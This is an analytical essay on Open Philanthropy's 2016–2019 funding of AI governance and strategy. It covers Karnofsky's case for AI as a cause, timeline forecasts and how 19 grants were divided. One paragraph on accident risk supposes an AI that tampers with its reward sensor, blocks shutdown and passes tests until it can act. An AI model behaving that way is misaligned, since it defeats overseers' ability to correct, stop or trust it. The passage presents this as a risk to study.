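# Open Philanthropy's funding of AI governance and strategy, 2016 to 2019

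## The foundation and how it chose what to fund

Open Philanthropy was a grantmaking organisation that advised Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and of the software company Asana, and Cari Tuna on giving away their fortune. Between 2016 and 2019 it became a leading funder of work on how governments, companies and researchers should handle AI systems far more capable than those of the time. Its grants paid for a seat on the board of the AI research company OpenAI, research at Oxford and a new think tank in Washington. It has been called Coefficient Giving since November 2025.

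### Whose money it was

Open Philanthropy grew out of GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld launched in 2007. GiveWell looks for charities backed by strong evidence and recommends them to donors large and small. In 2011 it opened a research arm, GiveWell Labs, that could consider any kind of giving in any field. GiveWell Labs partnered with Good Ventures, the foundation of Tuna and Moskovitz, and from then on worked for a few very rich donors rather than the general public.

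The two partners renamed the project in August 2014. Karnofsky (2014), in *Open Philanthropy Project (formerly GiveWell Labs)*, explained that "open" meant both open to many possible causes and open about the work. The new name was only a brand at first, and everyone working under it still formally belonged to GiveWell or Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy became a separate organisation on 1 June 2017. By then few staff worked on both projects, and Karnofsky (2017), in *The Open Philanthropy Project Is Now an Independent Organization*, also worried that Open Philanthropy's much more debatable work could damage GiveWell's reputation for being thorough and fairly uncontroversial.

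Open Philanthropy was a limited liability company that employed staff and recommended grants rather than making them itself. The money came from Good Ventures or from a donor-advised fund (an account at a charity, from which a donor proposes payments). The donors, Tuna and Moskovitz, sat on the company's five-person board. In the transcript of a June 2017 event (GiveWell, 2017), Karnofsky said that he and Tuna gave final approval to grants. He also said that grants in 2016 totaled over $100 million, excluding gifts to GiveWell's top charities.

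By the last renaming, the total had passed $4 billion. Coefficient Giving (2025) explained that the organisation changed its name because it wanted to advise many more donors. It also turned its program areas into funds that others could pay into. Its dedicated work with other donors had begun in earnest only in 2024, so it was mostly giving away one fortune when it made the AI grants of 2016 to 2019.

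### Three criteria for choosing a cause

Staff chose causes before they chose grants. They looked briefly at many fields, studied the promising ones in more depth, and then committed to a few. At each stage they applied three criteria. Importance is how many individuals a problem affects and how deeply. Neglectedness is how little philanthropic money already goes to it, on the theory that the first million dollars in a field does more than the hundredth. Tractability is how much progress new money could bring.

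Lead poisoning, a cause the organisation took up later, fits the criteria easily. Coefficient Giving attributes around a million deaths a year to lead. Philanthropists had been spending $10–15 million a year on it, under 1% of the funding for tuberculosis or malaria. There had also been a success in Bangladesh, where a 2019 study found lead in turmeric, the food safety authority acted, and blood lead levels then fell by roughly 30%.

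The results of AI grants are much harder to measure. A blood test can detect lead, but no comparable test can show whether a grant has made a future technology less dangerous. Coefficient Giving acknowledges that formal cost-effectiveness estimates for single grants are less informative for such goals, so it relies more on qualitative comparison and on choosing nearer goals that seem likely to help. Karnofsky argued in May 2016 that AI nonetheless did well on all three criteria.

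### Hits-based giving

Open Philanthropy was unusually willing to make grants that would probably fail. In *Hits-based giving*, Karnofsky (2016) compared philanthropy to venture capital, where a few enormous successes make up for many failures. Suppose one $1 million grant is certain to prevent 500 premature deaths, while another of the same size has a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 and a 90% chance of achieving nothing. The expected value of the second is 0.1 × 5,000 = 500 deaths prevented, so Open Philanthropy would rate the two as equally promising. If the second grant could prevent 6,000 deaths, its expected value would be 600, making it the better choice even though it would still usually fail.

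In the 2017 talk, Karnofsky described ten bets, nine of which fail while the tenth makes up for the rest. If each bet independently has a 10% chance of success, one in ten will succeed on average, but there is about a 35% chance (0.9 to the tenth power) that all ten fail. A small set of grants with no successes is therefore only weak evidence that the bets were bad, which makes it hard to judge the AI grants by their results.

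Karnofsky supported the argument with historical examples, including the Rockefeller Foundation's agricultural research, which led to the Green Revolution, and Katharine McCormick's funding of the work behind the contraceptive pill. In a footnote to the essay, he acknowledged possible survivorship bias, since foundations whose long shots failed are less likely to be remembered. In December of that year, Wildeford (2016), in *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, proposed a study to find out how often the method works and offered $1,500 to get it done.

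Karnofsky concluded from this that Open Philanthropy should not insist on strong evidence before funding something, defer to expert opinion, or go to great lengths to avoid conflicts of interest or intellectual bubbles, though it did want to know what experts thought. Many of its staff, including Karnofsky, belonged to effective altruism, a movement of people trying to work out how to do the most good, and so did many of their friends, advisers and potential grantees. He thought that barring friends from giving advice or seeking money would mean losing some of the best ideas. His safeguards were to disclose relevant ties to decision-makers, look hard for counter-arguments and consult colleagues who had no such ties.

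This seems the weakest part of the case. The arithmetic only works if the 10% is roughly right, and people who share the same assumptions would struggle to notice if it should have been 1%. The organisation has since moved some way towards the critics. In *Hits-Based Giving*, a later restatement, Coefficient Giving keeps the same worked example but acknowledges that its models and intuitions are probably too optimistic. It also rules out projects where staff can't tell what success would look like, and names bets that have not yet succeeded, including gene-drive research against malaria, which has advanced the science but not yet saved lives.

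### How a grant was made

Helen Toner, who managed the logistics of grantmaking, described the steps in *Our Grantmaking So Far*. Each grant had an investigator, usually the program officer in charge of the field. The investigator first asked how much money the grantee wanted, what different amounts would buy, who else might fund the work, and what could go wrong. The investigator then asked colleagues for permission to express "strong interest", a formal checkpoint meant to spare grantees from weeks of work on proposals that had no chance. The investigator and grantee settled the details only after that. The investigator then made the case for the grant in an internal write-up, which senior staff questioned. If they approved, Open Philanthropy recommended the grant to the charity that housed the donor-advised fund, which could legally refuse it.

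Under what senior staff called the 50/40/10 rule, they had to understand and support the case for at least half of a program officer's grantmaking. For up to another 40%, it was enough that they could easily imagine agreeing if they knew more. The last 10% needed only some basic checks. *Evolution of my views on potential risks of advanced artificial intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) described the whole process as designed to give major weight to the views of individual leaders and program officers, so it matters who these people were and what they believed.

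After approval, other staff turned the internal write-up into a public page with the reasons for the grant and the reservations about it. These pages are the main evidence of the funder's thinking. They are franker than most foundations' announcements, but they have limits. On the page for a $100,000 grant to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks to humanity's survival, Open Philanthropy notes that the investigator, program officer Nick Beckstead, reviewed the text but did not write it, and that the institute's staff also reviewed it. From March 2017 the organisation no longer wrote in detail about every grant. From August 2017 it stopped writing publicly about personal relationships with the organisations it worked with, which a reader worried about bubbles would want to know about.

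### What the funder meant by its terms

The grants aimed at "transformative AI". Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined this roughly as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. He then gave a more detailed version, under which AI counts if it fits any one of these descriptions:

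- It could do everything human scientists do in developing some other technology that goes on to drive such a transition.
- It could do, unaided and at about the cost of human workers, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or over half of its wages.
- It is itself the main driver, as very advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might be.

The term is deliberately looser than "artificial general intelligence", which means a machine able to do any intellectual task a person can. A system that could read the scientific literature, form hypotheses and design experiments might transform the world even if it were useless at most other tasks.

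People kept taking "transformative AI" to mean something smaller than Open Philanthropy intended. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Luke Muehlhauser blamed this on talk of a "4th industrial revolution", and charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history to show the scale he had in mind. On those charts, the change that followed the original Industrial Revolution dwarfs the effects of the Black Death and both world wars. Muehlhauser had run the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a small non-profit that does mathematical research on keeping advanced AI safe, before joining GiveWell as a research analyst. He later wrote Open Philanthropy's fullest public account of its governance grants.

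Muehlhauser's *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far* defined "AI governance" as the norms, policies, laws, processes, politics and institutions that will affect what the development and use of AI do to society. The term covers a company's internal rule on when to release a model as well as a statute. His example of successful governance came from nuclear weapons. As the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations paid for a task force on proliferation. Its report reached Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, and the law they introduced funded the dismantling of more than 7,600 warheads by 2013. Muehlhauser said he did not think AI risks resembled nuclear ones, but the example probably appealed to a grantmaker because foundation funding led to a change in the law within a year.

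"AI strategy" is the analysis that comes before such a law, covering how advanced AI might arrive and what each actor should do in each case. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky wanted institutions to think through different scenarios, work out how governments, companies and researchers should respond, and identify early signs of which scenario was coming. In one such scenario, a few conceptual breakthroughs make AI improve much faster than anyone expected. A strategist would ask what a government could usefully prepare in advance and what early signs it should watch for. Daniel Dewey, who became the program officer for AI risk, used the term "strategic risks" in *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* to mean harm caused by the way powerful actors react to the prospect of transformative AI.

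The funder also distinguished misuse from accidents. Misuse risk is harm from people using AI for bad ends, such as an authoritarian government using it to monitor its whole population. Accident risk is harm from a system behaving in ways nobody intended. Karnofsky gave the example of an AI system that learns by maximising a numerical reward. If it became capable enough, it might find that the surest way to a high score was to tamper with the sensor that reports the reward and then prevent anyone from switching the system off. It might also pass every test beforehand, because tampering only becomes possible for a sophisticated system with access to the real world.

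### The starting point in 2015

In March 2015, Open Philanthropy named AI risk a priority within its work on global catastrophes. Its first write-up on the subject, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, was a "shallow investigation", a brief review meant to decide whether a field deserved a longer one. It describes a tiny field in which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute each had about $1 million a year and a few other groups were just starting.

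Most of the existing argument concerned loss of control, in which a powerful system pursues a badly specified goal. The write-up discusses governance mainly as a gap in existing work. Dario Amodei, then a researcher at Baidu and one of the funder's scientific advisers, suggested that military and political uses of AI might be among the most serious and least studied risks, though also among the hardest to address. For instance, nuclear deterrence could become unstable if one country expected another to automate its military strategy. Open Philanthropy agreed that these risks might matter as much as loss of control, and noted that the most active organisations had not made them a major focus.

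Open Philanthropy did not want to campaign for regulation, which staff thought would be premature because the risks and policy options were too poorly understood. They guessed that careful research would make bad regulation less likely. They also worried about starting too soon, since the largest risks were probably at least a couple of decades off and people working closer to the time might do the important work better. But a research field takes time to grow, and many researchers in one survey had put a 10% chance on machines matching typical humans at most professions within ten years.

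The first sizeable grant followed that summer. The Future of Life Institute had held a conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015, after which Elon Musk pledged $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. The institute invited proposals for about $6 million of it, and nearly 300 applicants responded. Howie Lempel, then the program officer for global catastrophic risks, reviewed the first-round applications with Amodei's help and concluded that good proposals would go unfunded. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000, about a sixth of the combined total, and the institute funded 37 projects.

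The money also solved a practical problem. Musk's gift had to go out in equal parts over three years, so the institute would have struggled to spend all of it if it backed any one-year or two-year projects. Lempel and colleagues cared at least as much about the applicants as about the projects. This was the first formal call for proposals in the field, and they feared that academics who wrote strong applications and got nothing would not apply again. Their page on the grant also acknowledges that some projects might have found money elsewhere, and that the institute, which was both asking for funds and advising on how to spend them, had made the first-round proposals sound better than they were.

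A year and a half later the results looked mixed. Open Philanthropy estimated that about eight of the 37 projects had been below the bar for funding before its money arrived. Six of those had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than hoped. Lempel thought the grant had been worth the money but was less sure it had been worth his time. The assessment relied heavily on Lempel and on Dewey, who had helped the institute run the competition before joining Open Philanthropy, so neither was a detached judge. After briefly reviewing the six grants for policy and strategy projects, Open Philanthropy thought, with low confidence, that it probably would not have wanted to fund any of them itself.

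## The 2016 case for AI as a philanthropic opportunity

By September 2015 Open Philanthropy had made AI risk a higher priority. GiveWell's *Open Philanthropy Project Update* (2015) listed further investigation of the cause and a possible full-time hire among the staff's top priorities. Open Philanthropy hired Dewey, whom it had first paid to map the field. In two blog posts in May 2016, Karnofsky argued for going much further. He called AI risk an outstanding opportunity for a philanthropist and said that Open Philanthropy would make a larger bet on it that year than on any other cause.

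Karnofsky reasoned that AI might transform the world within 20 years, and that if it did, misuse or an accident could cause a global catastrophe. He argued that few people were working to prevent one and that some potentially helpful work could start immediately. He thought much of this was debatable, but he defended funding this work as a risk worth taking and promised a formal review in about a year.

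### At least 10% within 20 years

Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at 10% or more with "moderate robustness", and at 1% or more with "high robustness". By robustness he meant how well an estimate would survive further research. He was fairly confident that a maximally thorough investigation would arrive at 10% or more, and highly confident that it would arrive at 1% or more. He also thought it quite plausible that transformative AI was more than 100 years away.

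Karnofsky started with surveys of experts, which Muehlhauser had reviewed for him. In the most useful one, researchers asked the 100 most-cited living AI scientists when machines would match typical people in most professions. The median answers were a 10% chance by 2024, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2070, and the means were 2034, 2072 and 2168. These numbers fit Karnofsky's forecast, but he gave them little weight because he thought most respondents had answered off the cuff. He also thought the answers could be biased in either direction, because people who work on AI may be too enthusiastic about it but may also project past progress forward without allowing for the new money and researchers.

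Forecasts based on computing power helped even less. They estimate how much computation a human brain does and when a computer that powerful will be affordable. One method implied that such a computer was already available for about $3 an hour, while another put the date between 2042 and 2087. Muehlhauser noted that estimates of the brain's computation differ by many orders of magnitude, and that most AI scientists he had spoken to expected software to be the bottleneck. He concluded that we know "very little" about when human-level AI will arrive, and his own 70% confidence interval ran from 10 to 120 years.

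Karnofsky relied mostly on long conversations with three technical advisers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, who were all early-career machine learning researchers and close friends of his. Much of the discussion was about whether AI needed many specialised insights or only a few general ones. A machine scientist, for instance, would have to read papers, pick promising questions and design experiments. Progress will probably be slow if each task needs its own kind of algorithm, but it could be sudden if one general method can learn all of them.

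Deep learning, which trains large layered networks on data, had made the second possibility look more realistic. In an annual image-recognition contest, the best team's error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.6% in 2015, below a trained human's 5.1%. Deep learning also reduced errors in speech recognition, and in March 2016 it helped the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in four games out of five. Karnofsky thought there was a real chance that deep learning, plus perhaps one to three similarly general breakthroughs, would be enough for transformative AI.

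The advisers then tried to list the important kinds of reasoning that machines still could not do. Three other early-career researchers joined them for a meeting at Open Philanthropy's offices, and the six kept refining the list. The list was not clearly long, and nothing on it clearly needed a decade or more of trial and error. Karnofsky contrasted this with growing meat from stem cells, where one can name several slow steps in advance. Taken together, the researchers' own estimates pointed to a 10% or greater chance of transformative AI within 20 years.

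Nobody outside the group could check this, because the researchers had not published the list. Karnofsky acknowledged that although readers could verify his account of the surveys, the surveys alone would not justify his view. To judge the open problems as he did, readers would have to become experts or come to trust some experts themselves. The public case therefore did not establish the number that made the cause urgent. That number depended heavily on the impressions of six young researchers, and people who have just chosen a career in a field probably expect more of it than most people do.

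Karnofsky had a better answer to the charge of "Pascal's mugging", an argument in which the stakes are so enormous that even a negligible probability seems to justify action. He had attacked such arguments himself, including in the case of AI. He replied that his estimate would have been lower if the list of open problems had been longer and more varied, or if his advisers had been more pessimistic. He also did not give every exciting technology a 10% chance, and put the chance that stem-cell meat would compete with ordinary meat within 20 years at 5% or less.

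The forecast's 20 years are not yet up, and a probability of at least 10% is hard to refute whatever happens. The most scathing criticism has come from Eliezer Yudkowsky, the researcher whose warnings, made through the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, first brought the subject to Karnofsky's attention. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky (2025) argued that Open Philanthropy had expected AI too late and had let that belief control its funding. He compared publicly conceding a 10% chance by 2036 to a man in an expensive suit telling passengers on a sinking ship that it has a 10% chance of going down within the week.

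Karnofsky replied in the comments on the LessWrong version of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* that a 10–50% chance by 2036 had been plenty to justify urgent action, and that he now put the chance above 50%. His reply seems right about the 2016 decision. Open Philanthropy made AI a priority because it might come early, and a higher estimate would have strengthened a case he already accepted.

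### Why a 10% chance was enough

Karnofsky expected AI to do more good than harm, through benefits such as better medical diagnosis, safer roads and faster science. But he thought the damage from misuse could be nearly limitless, since AI that sped up research might give a dictator or a terrorist some other enormously powerful technology. He did not think a catastrophic accident was very likely, because he expected people to take precautions, though a race to deploy new systems could lead them to take too few. He gave less priority to the loss of jobs to automation, because he thought it would probably happen gradually, leave time to respond and attract more attention from others.

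Karnofsky then compared the stakes with those of other causes. In its work on American policy, Open Philanthropy looked for reforms that might be worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year. If AI work has only a 10% chance of mattering within 20 years, its stakes have to be more than ten times as large for it to have the higher expected value. In Open Philanthropy's main post on the cause, Karnofsky judged that they were that large. He compared AI with the agricultural and industrial revolutions, and he could think of nothing else as likely to change the world so much so soon with such a wide gap between the best and worst outcomes.

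He had considered cheap clean energy, radically better manufacturing and biological advances that could remake the human body. He did not think most such developments were much more likely than transformative AI over the next 20 years. The main exception was pandemics, which Open Philanthropy was already working on. He also thought rapid progress in AI might make several of the others happen sooner.

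Twenty years is a short time for a philanthropist who has to help a field grow before it can do anything useful. Open Philanthropy was also considering a nearer date than in its first investigation, when it had thought it plausible that machines would match most human mental abilities "some time this century". Karnofsky said that if he had seen a negligible chance within 20 years, AI would still have been a focus area but would not have ranked so high.

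### Who else was working on it

Thousands of people worked on AI, and companies funded much of the research, but very little of it was about reducing risks. The few organisations specialising in those risks mostly had ties to effective altruism, and few of their staff had much experience in mainstream machine learning. Mainstream researchers had little reason to take up the subject because neither their culture nor their institutions rewarded it. Karnofsky wanted leading researchers to play a major part in this work, and more institutions with real policy expertise.

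Open Philanthropy also faced little competition from other donors. Elon Musk had paid for most of the Future of Life Institute's programme but was now putting his time and much of his money into OpenAI, then a non-profit. Karnofsky knew of no other private funder on a similar scale. Government funders had some interest but seemed heavily constrained.

OpenAI made this part of the case harder to assess because its backers had committed $1 billion and its aims included reducing risks. Karnofsky accepted that OpenAI and other well-funded labs might do all the important work, which would make his plans unnecessary. That seems a more serious worry for technical work than for policy, because labs have more reason to make their systems behave as intended than to pay for independent advice on how governments should treat labs.

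### Whether anyone could do useful work yet

Tractability had long been Karnofsky's biggest reservation. He had put a lot of weight on the argument that AI methods would change so much before transformative AI arrived that earlier safety research would be irrelevant. Two things weakened that argument for him. If transformative AI might arrive within 20 years, then in the scenarios that mattered most, the methods might still resemble those of 2016. His advisers had also by then shown him several specific problems that researchers could start on.

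He could describe those problems in some detail for technical work. One was how to get a system to learn what people value from their behavior. Another was how to get a system to detect when its surroundings no longer resemble its training data, so that it isn't overconfident in unfamiliar conditions. He thought such work could be directly useful, lead to better techniques later, or give people who cared about the risks something concrete to work on together.

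He had much less to say about strategy and policy. He "preliminarily" felt there was useful work to do, but he gave no comparable list of problems. His main suggestion was to start with more immediate questions, such as how to limit the misuse of advanced surveillance and drones, and work from there towards transformative AI. The case for the governance grants of the next three years was therefore much less developed at the outset than the case for the technical ones.

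Policy work could also backfire. Karnofsky thought that regulating AI in 2016 would probably be unhelpful or even harmful, because it might slow down systems that posed few risks and did a lot of good, or drive research underground or abroad. Experts paid by Open Philanthropy to study misuse would have an incentive to draw as much attention to it as possible, and their warnings might lead to the regulation he wanted to avoid. AI researchers who opposed regulation might then turn against any discussion of the risks.

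Karnofsky still saw a role for funders in policy. The press had already given AI risk a good deal of attention, some of it exaggerated, so he thought premature regulation was a danger with or without his grants. He wanted institutions that could offer credible public advice on whether and when governments should intervene, even if those institutions only argued against intervention for the foreseeable future. He did not say what signs should persuade such an institution to change its advice.

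The hardest step in the argument is from AI's importance to the claim that grants can do something useful about it. Suppose, using figures that are not Karnofsky's, that transformative AI has a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years and, if it arrives, a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe that kills a billion people. A grant programme that would avert one in a thousand such catastrophes prevents 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.001 × 1 billion = 5,000 deaths in expectation. If it would avert only one in 100,000, it prevents 50. If the grants would make a catastrophe slightly more likely, they cause deaths in expectation.

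Karnofsky spent months on the first of those three probabilities and gave no number for the last. He acknowledged that it would be easy to do harm while trying to do good, and that planning for such a distant and poorly understood technology might be futile. High stakes magnify the harm from a bad grant as much as the benefit from a good one, so AI's importance alone does not make it a good philanthropic opportunity.

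His fallback was to increase the number of people thinking about the risks, especially people with strong technical backgrounds, who might be useful later even if their early projects led nowhere. Open Philanthropy was already prepared to support fields in this way for years, for example in immigration policy. This is a reasonable response to uncertainty about which research will matter. It helps less with the fear of backfiring, since a larger field has more people who might attract the wrong sort of attention.

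### A bet of time more than money

In 2016, Karnofsky saw few "shovel-ready" AI grants, meaning ones that staff could investigate and recommend fairly quickly, and he was not sure of finding any very large ones that year. This would normally have counted against a cause, because Open Philanthropy had plenty of money but was short of staff. He made an exception for AI because he thought that time spent on it in 2016 would lead to much better grants later.

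The AI work mainly required the attention of senior staff. According to Coefficient Giving's *Our Progress in 2015 and Plans for 2016*, Dewey would work on AI full-time, and Karnofsky and Beckstead would each give it significant time. Under the same plan, three other causes (criminal justice reform, farm animal welfare and biosecurity) were each expected to receive at least $10 million in grants. In Coefficient Giving's *Our Progress in 2016 and Plans for 2017*, staff still described management time as the bottleneck, after a year in which they had recommended more than five times as much money as in 2015. Dewey said in his 2017 talk that AI was still taking up a lot of senior staff time.

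Karnofsky expected the money to go eventually to four main kinds of grant:

- quick grants to organisations and researchers already working on the risks
- support for the most important technical problems, through academic centres, calls for proposals, workshops or individual researchers
- independent analysis of strategy and policy, including how to reduce misuse
- "pipeline building", such as fellowships for people who would know both machine learning and the risks in depth

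He left room for other opportunities too, and warned that it could be a long time before Open Philanthropy was recommending large sums.

### What AI researchers told the funder

In about the two months before the post, staff discussed their plans with AI researchers they had no strong relationship with, and made a particular effort to find critics. They had requested 35 conversations and held 25 by the time Karnofsky wrote. About three-quarters of those were with tenure-track academics or senior researchers at private labs, and the rest were with students and junior researchers.

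Staff met fewer strong sceptics than they had expected. Most of the researchers had not spent much time on the subject, but those who had views generally supported the plans. This made Karnofsky slightly more confident. He also reported that a couple of the researchers were highly sceptical, and that a few prominent people who he thought might be as well had declined to talk.

The conversations with 25 researchers would probably have revealed any well-known technical reason to dismiss the whole subject. They were much weaker evidence that the field agreed with Karnofsky. The researchers most likely to disagree were missing, many of the conversations were short, and researchers may be more polite than usual to a foundation that plans to fund research. The conversations were all confidential, so nobody else can judge how strong the objections were.

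### How Karnofsky changed his mind

Karnofsky had been a sceptic for years. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, which he published in September 2016, he traced the change in his views back to 2007, when he first heard the argument that a powerful AI system might not share human values. He found the argument interesting, but hardly anyone with relevant expertise endorsed it, and he assumed that the experts had good counter-arguments that they had not bothered to state.

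By 2012 Karnofsky thought he knew the main counter-argument, and he published a long critique of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that distinguished "tools" from "agents". A tool, like a route planner, works out an answer and leaves a person to act on it, while an agent acts on its own to reach a goal. Much of the danger seemed to come from agents, and he saw no good reason to expect people to build AI as agents.

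Karnofsky's confidence in the silent experts began to fade after he moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people who worked on AI. Their colleagues mostly seemed uninterested in the risks or afraid of looking unserious, and did not necessarily have specific reasons for dismissing them. In 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about the dangers of machines far cleverer than people. Karnofsky had skimmed it beforehand and expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it, but it attracted a lot of praise. Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, agreed that getting machines to share human values was a real problem. The book's critics did not persuade Karnofsky, and none that he saw used his argument about tools and agents.

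Reports from the Puerto Rico conference settled the question for him. He was also learning more about machine learning. Reinforcement learning, or training by reward, suggested to him that agents might be easier to build than tools. Deep learning produced systems whose workings were very hard to inspect, whereas he had expected people to be able to see what an AI was doing. During 2015 he also came to expect transformative AI much sooner.

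Karnofsky (2016), in *Three Key Issues I’ve Changed My Mind About*, concluded that no academic field could count as "the locus of relevant expertise" on these risks. This explains the experts' silence well, and he deserves credit for giving up a position he had defended at length in public. But learning that experts have no strong objection to an idea only removes a reason to doubt it. The lack of a relevant field also leaves a funder with hardly anyone to consult except people who have thought about the subject for years, most of whom took it up because they already believed it was important.

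Karnofsky listed among his reservations the risk of an echo chamber, his own term, in which his closest advisers and the effective altruism community reinforced his views. Over the same years he had come to trust that community much more, partly because it had worried about AI early, and he now planned to give more weight to arguments that its members took seriously. He shared a house with Beckstead, who had come to Open Philanthropy from Bostrom's institute. He thought his social circle had influenced him, but only in a fairly minor way. People are poor judges of this sort of influence on themselves, so his assurance is weak evidence.

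Open Philanthropy later published much more of the reasoning behind its forecast. When Karnofsky restated the forecast in 2021, in *Where AI Forecasting Stands Today* on Cold Takes, he still gave transformative AI more than a 10% chance by 2036, and he added a chance of about 50% by 2060. By then he could cite a series of technical reports instead of private conversations. *Red Teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI Timelines*, an outside review of those reports, essentially agreed with his reading and found that six of the nine pieces of evidence in his summary were Open Philanthropy's own analyses.

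## How the money was divided

Open Philanthropy made its first large AI grant, $30 million to OpenAI, in March 2017, only ten months after Karnofsky had warned that the wait might be long. In January 2019 it gave Georgetown University $55 million to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank in Washington. These two grants account for 78% of the $108.9 million in the table below, and the other 17 total $23.9 million.

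### The 19 grants

This selection of grants comes from a footnote to Muehlhauser's 2020 review, which lists those that Open Philanthropy had made at least partly for their effect on AI governance. Many of them also paid for other work, such as technical research or biosecurity, so he estimated how much of each had supported governance. He then sorted the grants into three bands, with cut-offs at 35% and 90% that he chose for convenience. He called the estimates "just guesses" and said they had no official role in budgeting. The amounts come from the grant records of Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures.

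| Year | Recipient | Amount | Governance share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | George Mason University, for the economist Robin Hanson | $277,435 | over 90% |
| 2016 | Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group | $199,000 | 35–90% |
| 2016 | Future of Life Institute | $100,000 | under 35% |
| 2016 | AI Impacts, a small research group | $32,000 | 35–90% |
| 2017 | OpenAI | $30,000,000 | 35–90% |
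| 2017 | Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford | $1,995,425 | under 35% |
| 2017 | UCLA School of Law, for Edward Parson and Richard Re | $1,536,222 | over 90% |
| 2017 | Yale University, for the political scientist Allan Dafoe | $299,320 | over 90% |
| 2017 | Center for a New American Security, a think tank, for Richard Danzig | $260,000 | over 90% |
| 2017 | Future of Life Institute | $100,000 | under 35% |
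| 2018 | Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford | $12,250,810 | under 35% |
| 2018 | 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice | $510,000 | under 35% |
| 2018 | University of Oxford, for Dafoe | $429,770 | over 90% |
| 2018 | Center for a New American Security, for Danzig | $400,352 | over 90% |
| 2018 | Wilson Center, a Washington research institute | $400,000 | over 90% |
| 2018 | Future of Life Institute | $250,000 | under 35% |
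| 2018 | AI Impacts | $100,000 | 35–90% |
| 2019 | Georgetown University, for the new think tank | $55,000,000 | over 90% |
| 2019 | 80,000 Hours | $4,795,803 | under 35% |

The median grant is the Wilson Center's $400,000, while the mean is $5.7 million.

Some of the amounts were less certain than they appear. Oxford Martin School's *£13.3m boost for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute* (2018) announced an award of which only £6 million was a firm commitment. The rest depended on recruiting staff. According to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — Work on Global Catastrophic Risks*, the foundation revised the amount five times, most recently in January 2021. The $12.25 million in the 2018 row therefore probably includes money the foundation committed well after 2018.

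Muehlhauser's list also omits two general support grants to organisations that appear elsewhere on it. Good Ventures records a 2017 grant of $1,125,000 to 80,000 Hours, and Open Philanthropy records a 2019 grant of $100,000 to the Future of Life Institute. If both belong in the lowest band, they would add at most about $430,000 to the governance total, so omitting them makes little difference.

A search of only the foundation's AI category would produce yet another list. Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, was writing about several dangerous technologies. Good Ventures' *CNAS — Technological Risks and National Security* lists his first grant under global catastrophic risks, and Open Philanthropy's *Center for a New American Security — Outreach on Technological Risk* lists the second there too. Muehlhauser still rated both as over 90% governance.

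### How much of it went to governance

The eight grants in the top band total $58,603,099. The grant to Georgetown makes up 94% of that, and the other seven total $3.6 million. The total for all 19 grants depends on where each falls within its band. In the following table, the low estimate counts 90% of each grant in the top band, 35% of each in the middle band and none of those in the bottom band. The high estimate counts 100%, 90% and 35% respectively.

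| Band | Grants | Full value | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 90% | 8 | $58.6 million | $52.7 million | $58.6 million |
| 35–90% | 4 | $30.3 million | $10.6 million | $27.3 million |
| Under 35% | 7 | $20.0 million | $0 | $7.0 million |
| All | 19 | $108.9 million | $63.4 million | $92.9 million |

(Some columns do not add up exactly because of rounding.)

The OpenAI grant accounts for more than half of the $29.5 million gap between the two estimates, since it counts as $10.5 million of governance spending at 35% and $27 million at 90%. Counting the top band in full and adding only the four mixed grants gives a total of $69.2 million with the mixed grants at their low end and $85.9 million at their high end.

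OpenAI's place in the band is unclear. Good Ventures' *OpenAI — General Support* describes most of OpenAI's work at the time as technical research to advance the state of the art, so even 35% seems generous as a share of what the money paid for. But the same page lists the partnership, rather than the funding, as the main expected source of benefit. Karnofsky was to join the board and, with one other member, oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance. A much higher share is defensible if it is meant to reflect what Open Philanthropy wanted in return. Muehlhauser was estimating how much of each grant "effectively supported" governance work, which sounds closer to what the money paid for, so the lower totals seem more likely to be right.

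### Georgetown, OpenAI and Oxford

Georgetown's grant was almost twice the size of OpenAI's, mostly because it ran longer. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* gives a term of five years, or $11 million a year. OpenAI was to receive $10 million a year for three years. If Georgetown's money arrived in equal yearly instalments, the think tank had received about $11 million by the end of 2019, when OpenAI had probably received all or nearly all of its $30 million. The table records commitments, so Georgetown's share of the funding in those four years looks larger than it would in a table of payments.

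Good Ventures gave Yale $299,320 in 2017 for Dafoe's research on the global politics of advanced AI, and it lists $429,770 for Oxford in 2018, after Dafoe had moved there. Georgetown's grant was about 75 times the $729,090 total for these two academic research grants.

That ratio overstates the difference, because the Future of Humanity Institute's two larger grants also helped pay for its Governance of AI program, which Dafoe led. Muehlhauser put both grants in the bottom band, which goes up to 35%. If the program received the full 35% of each, it got another $5 million, and Georgetown's grant was about ten times as large as the total support for Dafoe and the program. The true ratio must be between ten and 75.

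The same pattern holds across the top band. Georgetown, the Wilson Center and Danzig, whose projects were mainly meant to inform governments, received $56.1 million. Academic research led by Dafoe, Hanson, and Parson and Re received $2.5 million. The largest of those research grants went to UCLA, and Open Philanthropy's *UCLA School of Law — AI Governance* says that Parson and Re planned to use it to hire two fellows for three years. A think tank needs a far larger staff and can absorb much more money at once, so the sums are a poor guide to how highly Open Philanthropy valued each kind of work.

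### Technical research and the rest of the foundation's giving

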